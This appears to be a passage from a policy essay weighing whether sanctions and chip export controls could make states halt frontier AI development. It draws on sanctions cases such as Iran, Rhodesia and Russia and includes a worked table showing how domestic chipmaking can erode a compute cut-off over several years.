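Many famous sanctions cases were about territory, whereas a halt to frontier AI development requires restraint, which could be easier to concede. Returning Crimea would be a public defeat for any Russian leader, but a government that cancels a training run gives nothing to its rival and can claim that it was being careful. On the other hand, an army can complete its withdrawal from a province in weeks, while a halt has to be maintained, perhaps for decades, as governments and their rivals change.

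Pressure to stop frontier AI development would also need a higher success rate. Researchers usually treat sanctions that work half the time as impressive, but Scher and colleagues think that not even one state can be allowed to build superintelligence. If ten states are tempted and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of complying, the chance that all ten comply is only 35 per cent. On this view, pressure that simply fails is nearly as bad as pressure that backfires, which explains why the draft goes on to allow force.

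But the possibility of force may affect how targets respond to sanctions. A government that sees a trade ban as the step before an airstrike has a reason to hide its chips before negotiating. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and the Security Council lifted most of its sanctions. The United States later left the deal, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Iran's own conduct had changed by then, so the case can be read in more than one way, but other governments may still conclude that accepting limits does not guarantee safety.

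### The case for slowing a state that refuses

Supporters of pressure can reply that it can work without a concession. If the target has fewer chips, it will take longer to build dangerous systems even if it rejects the demand. The chip controls on China give this argument some support, since they seem to have reduced its supply of advanced computing.

How long the benefit lasts depends on how quickly the target's own industry grows. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and would double it every year without sanctions. The sanctions cut it to 30 units, but they also bring customers and subsidies to the country's chipmakers, so its computing power then grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

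| Years after the cut-off | Without sanctions | With sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 1 | 200 | 75 |
| 3 | 800 | 469 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 2,930 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 7,324 |

In this example the sanctions work for five years and have backfired by the sixth. If the domestic industry grew no faster than imports would have, the country would never catch up to where it would have been without sanctions. The coalition can influence which outcome occurs, mainly by controlling the machines and memory that a domestic industry needs.

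A five-year delay could be very valuable. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Controls that widened the gap would make a longer pause possible, but they would not improve safety if American companies used the extra time to build the same systems first. The argument for delay therefore holds only if the government imposing the controls intends to use the time for safety, and the current chip controls serve a policy of winning the AI race.

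### Design choices that the evidence favours

A coalition that wanted to reduce the risk of backfire could start with threats, since governments that are willing to give way tend to do so early. But a threat also gives the target time to prepare. Rhodesia prepared for the sanctions it expected, and Russian arms makers probably did the same after 2014. A short deadline would limit stockpiling but leave less time to negotiate.

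Stating the terms for lifting sanctions should also help, because a target has no reason to comply if the sanctions will continue anyway. The draft requires publishing the conditions for ending sabotage or military action, and that requirement could extend to sanctions. But someone has to certify that the target has met the terms, which is difficult when 1,000 chips could be anywhere. The limits might also change, because the draft would let a technical body adjust the thresholds, subject to a veto by an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. The body would need that power because training keeps getting more efficient, but a small country would be promising to obey a rule that two others could tighten.

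The experience of Rhodesia and Russia suggests that a coalition should close alternative supply routes. If it blocks finished AI chips first and leaves the tools and parts on sale, it gives domestic chipmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. If it blocks both, few countries could respond by building their own chips. Blocking both would also harm some states that have done nothing wrong, and the more thoroughly a coalition controls the supply, the more reason every country has to find a source outside it. Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to invest in making their own advanced chips for security, and a country that succeeded would be harder to cut off.

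The theory most supports a limit that binds the sender, since it reduces what the target risks by conceding. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University quoted by TAG24, suggests keeping chip exports out of the AI talks to improve the atmosphere. That might work for talks on incident reports, but it would be hard for talks on a halt, because inspectors would have to count the same chips that Washington wants to withhold for competitive reasons.

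Rewards for joining are less likely than penalties to anger people. Members of the proposed coalition could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval, which outsiders would not have. But a state could join, collect the benefits and leave. To guard against this, the draft treats sales of chip-making machines more strictly than sales of chips, and requires a departing member to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to keep either promise.
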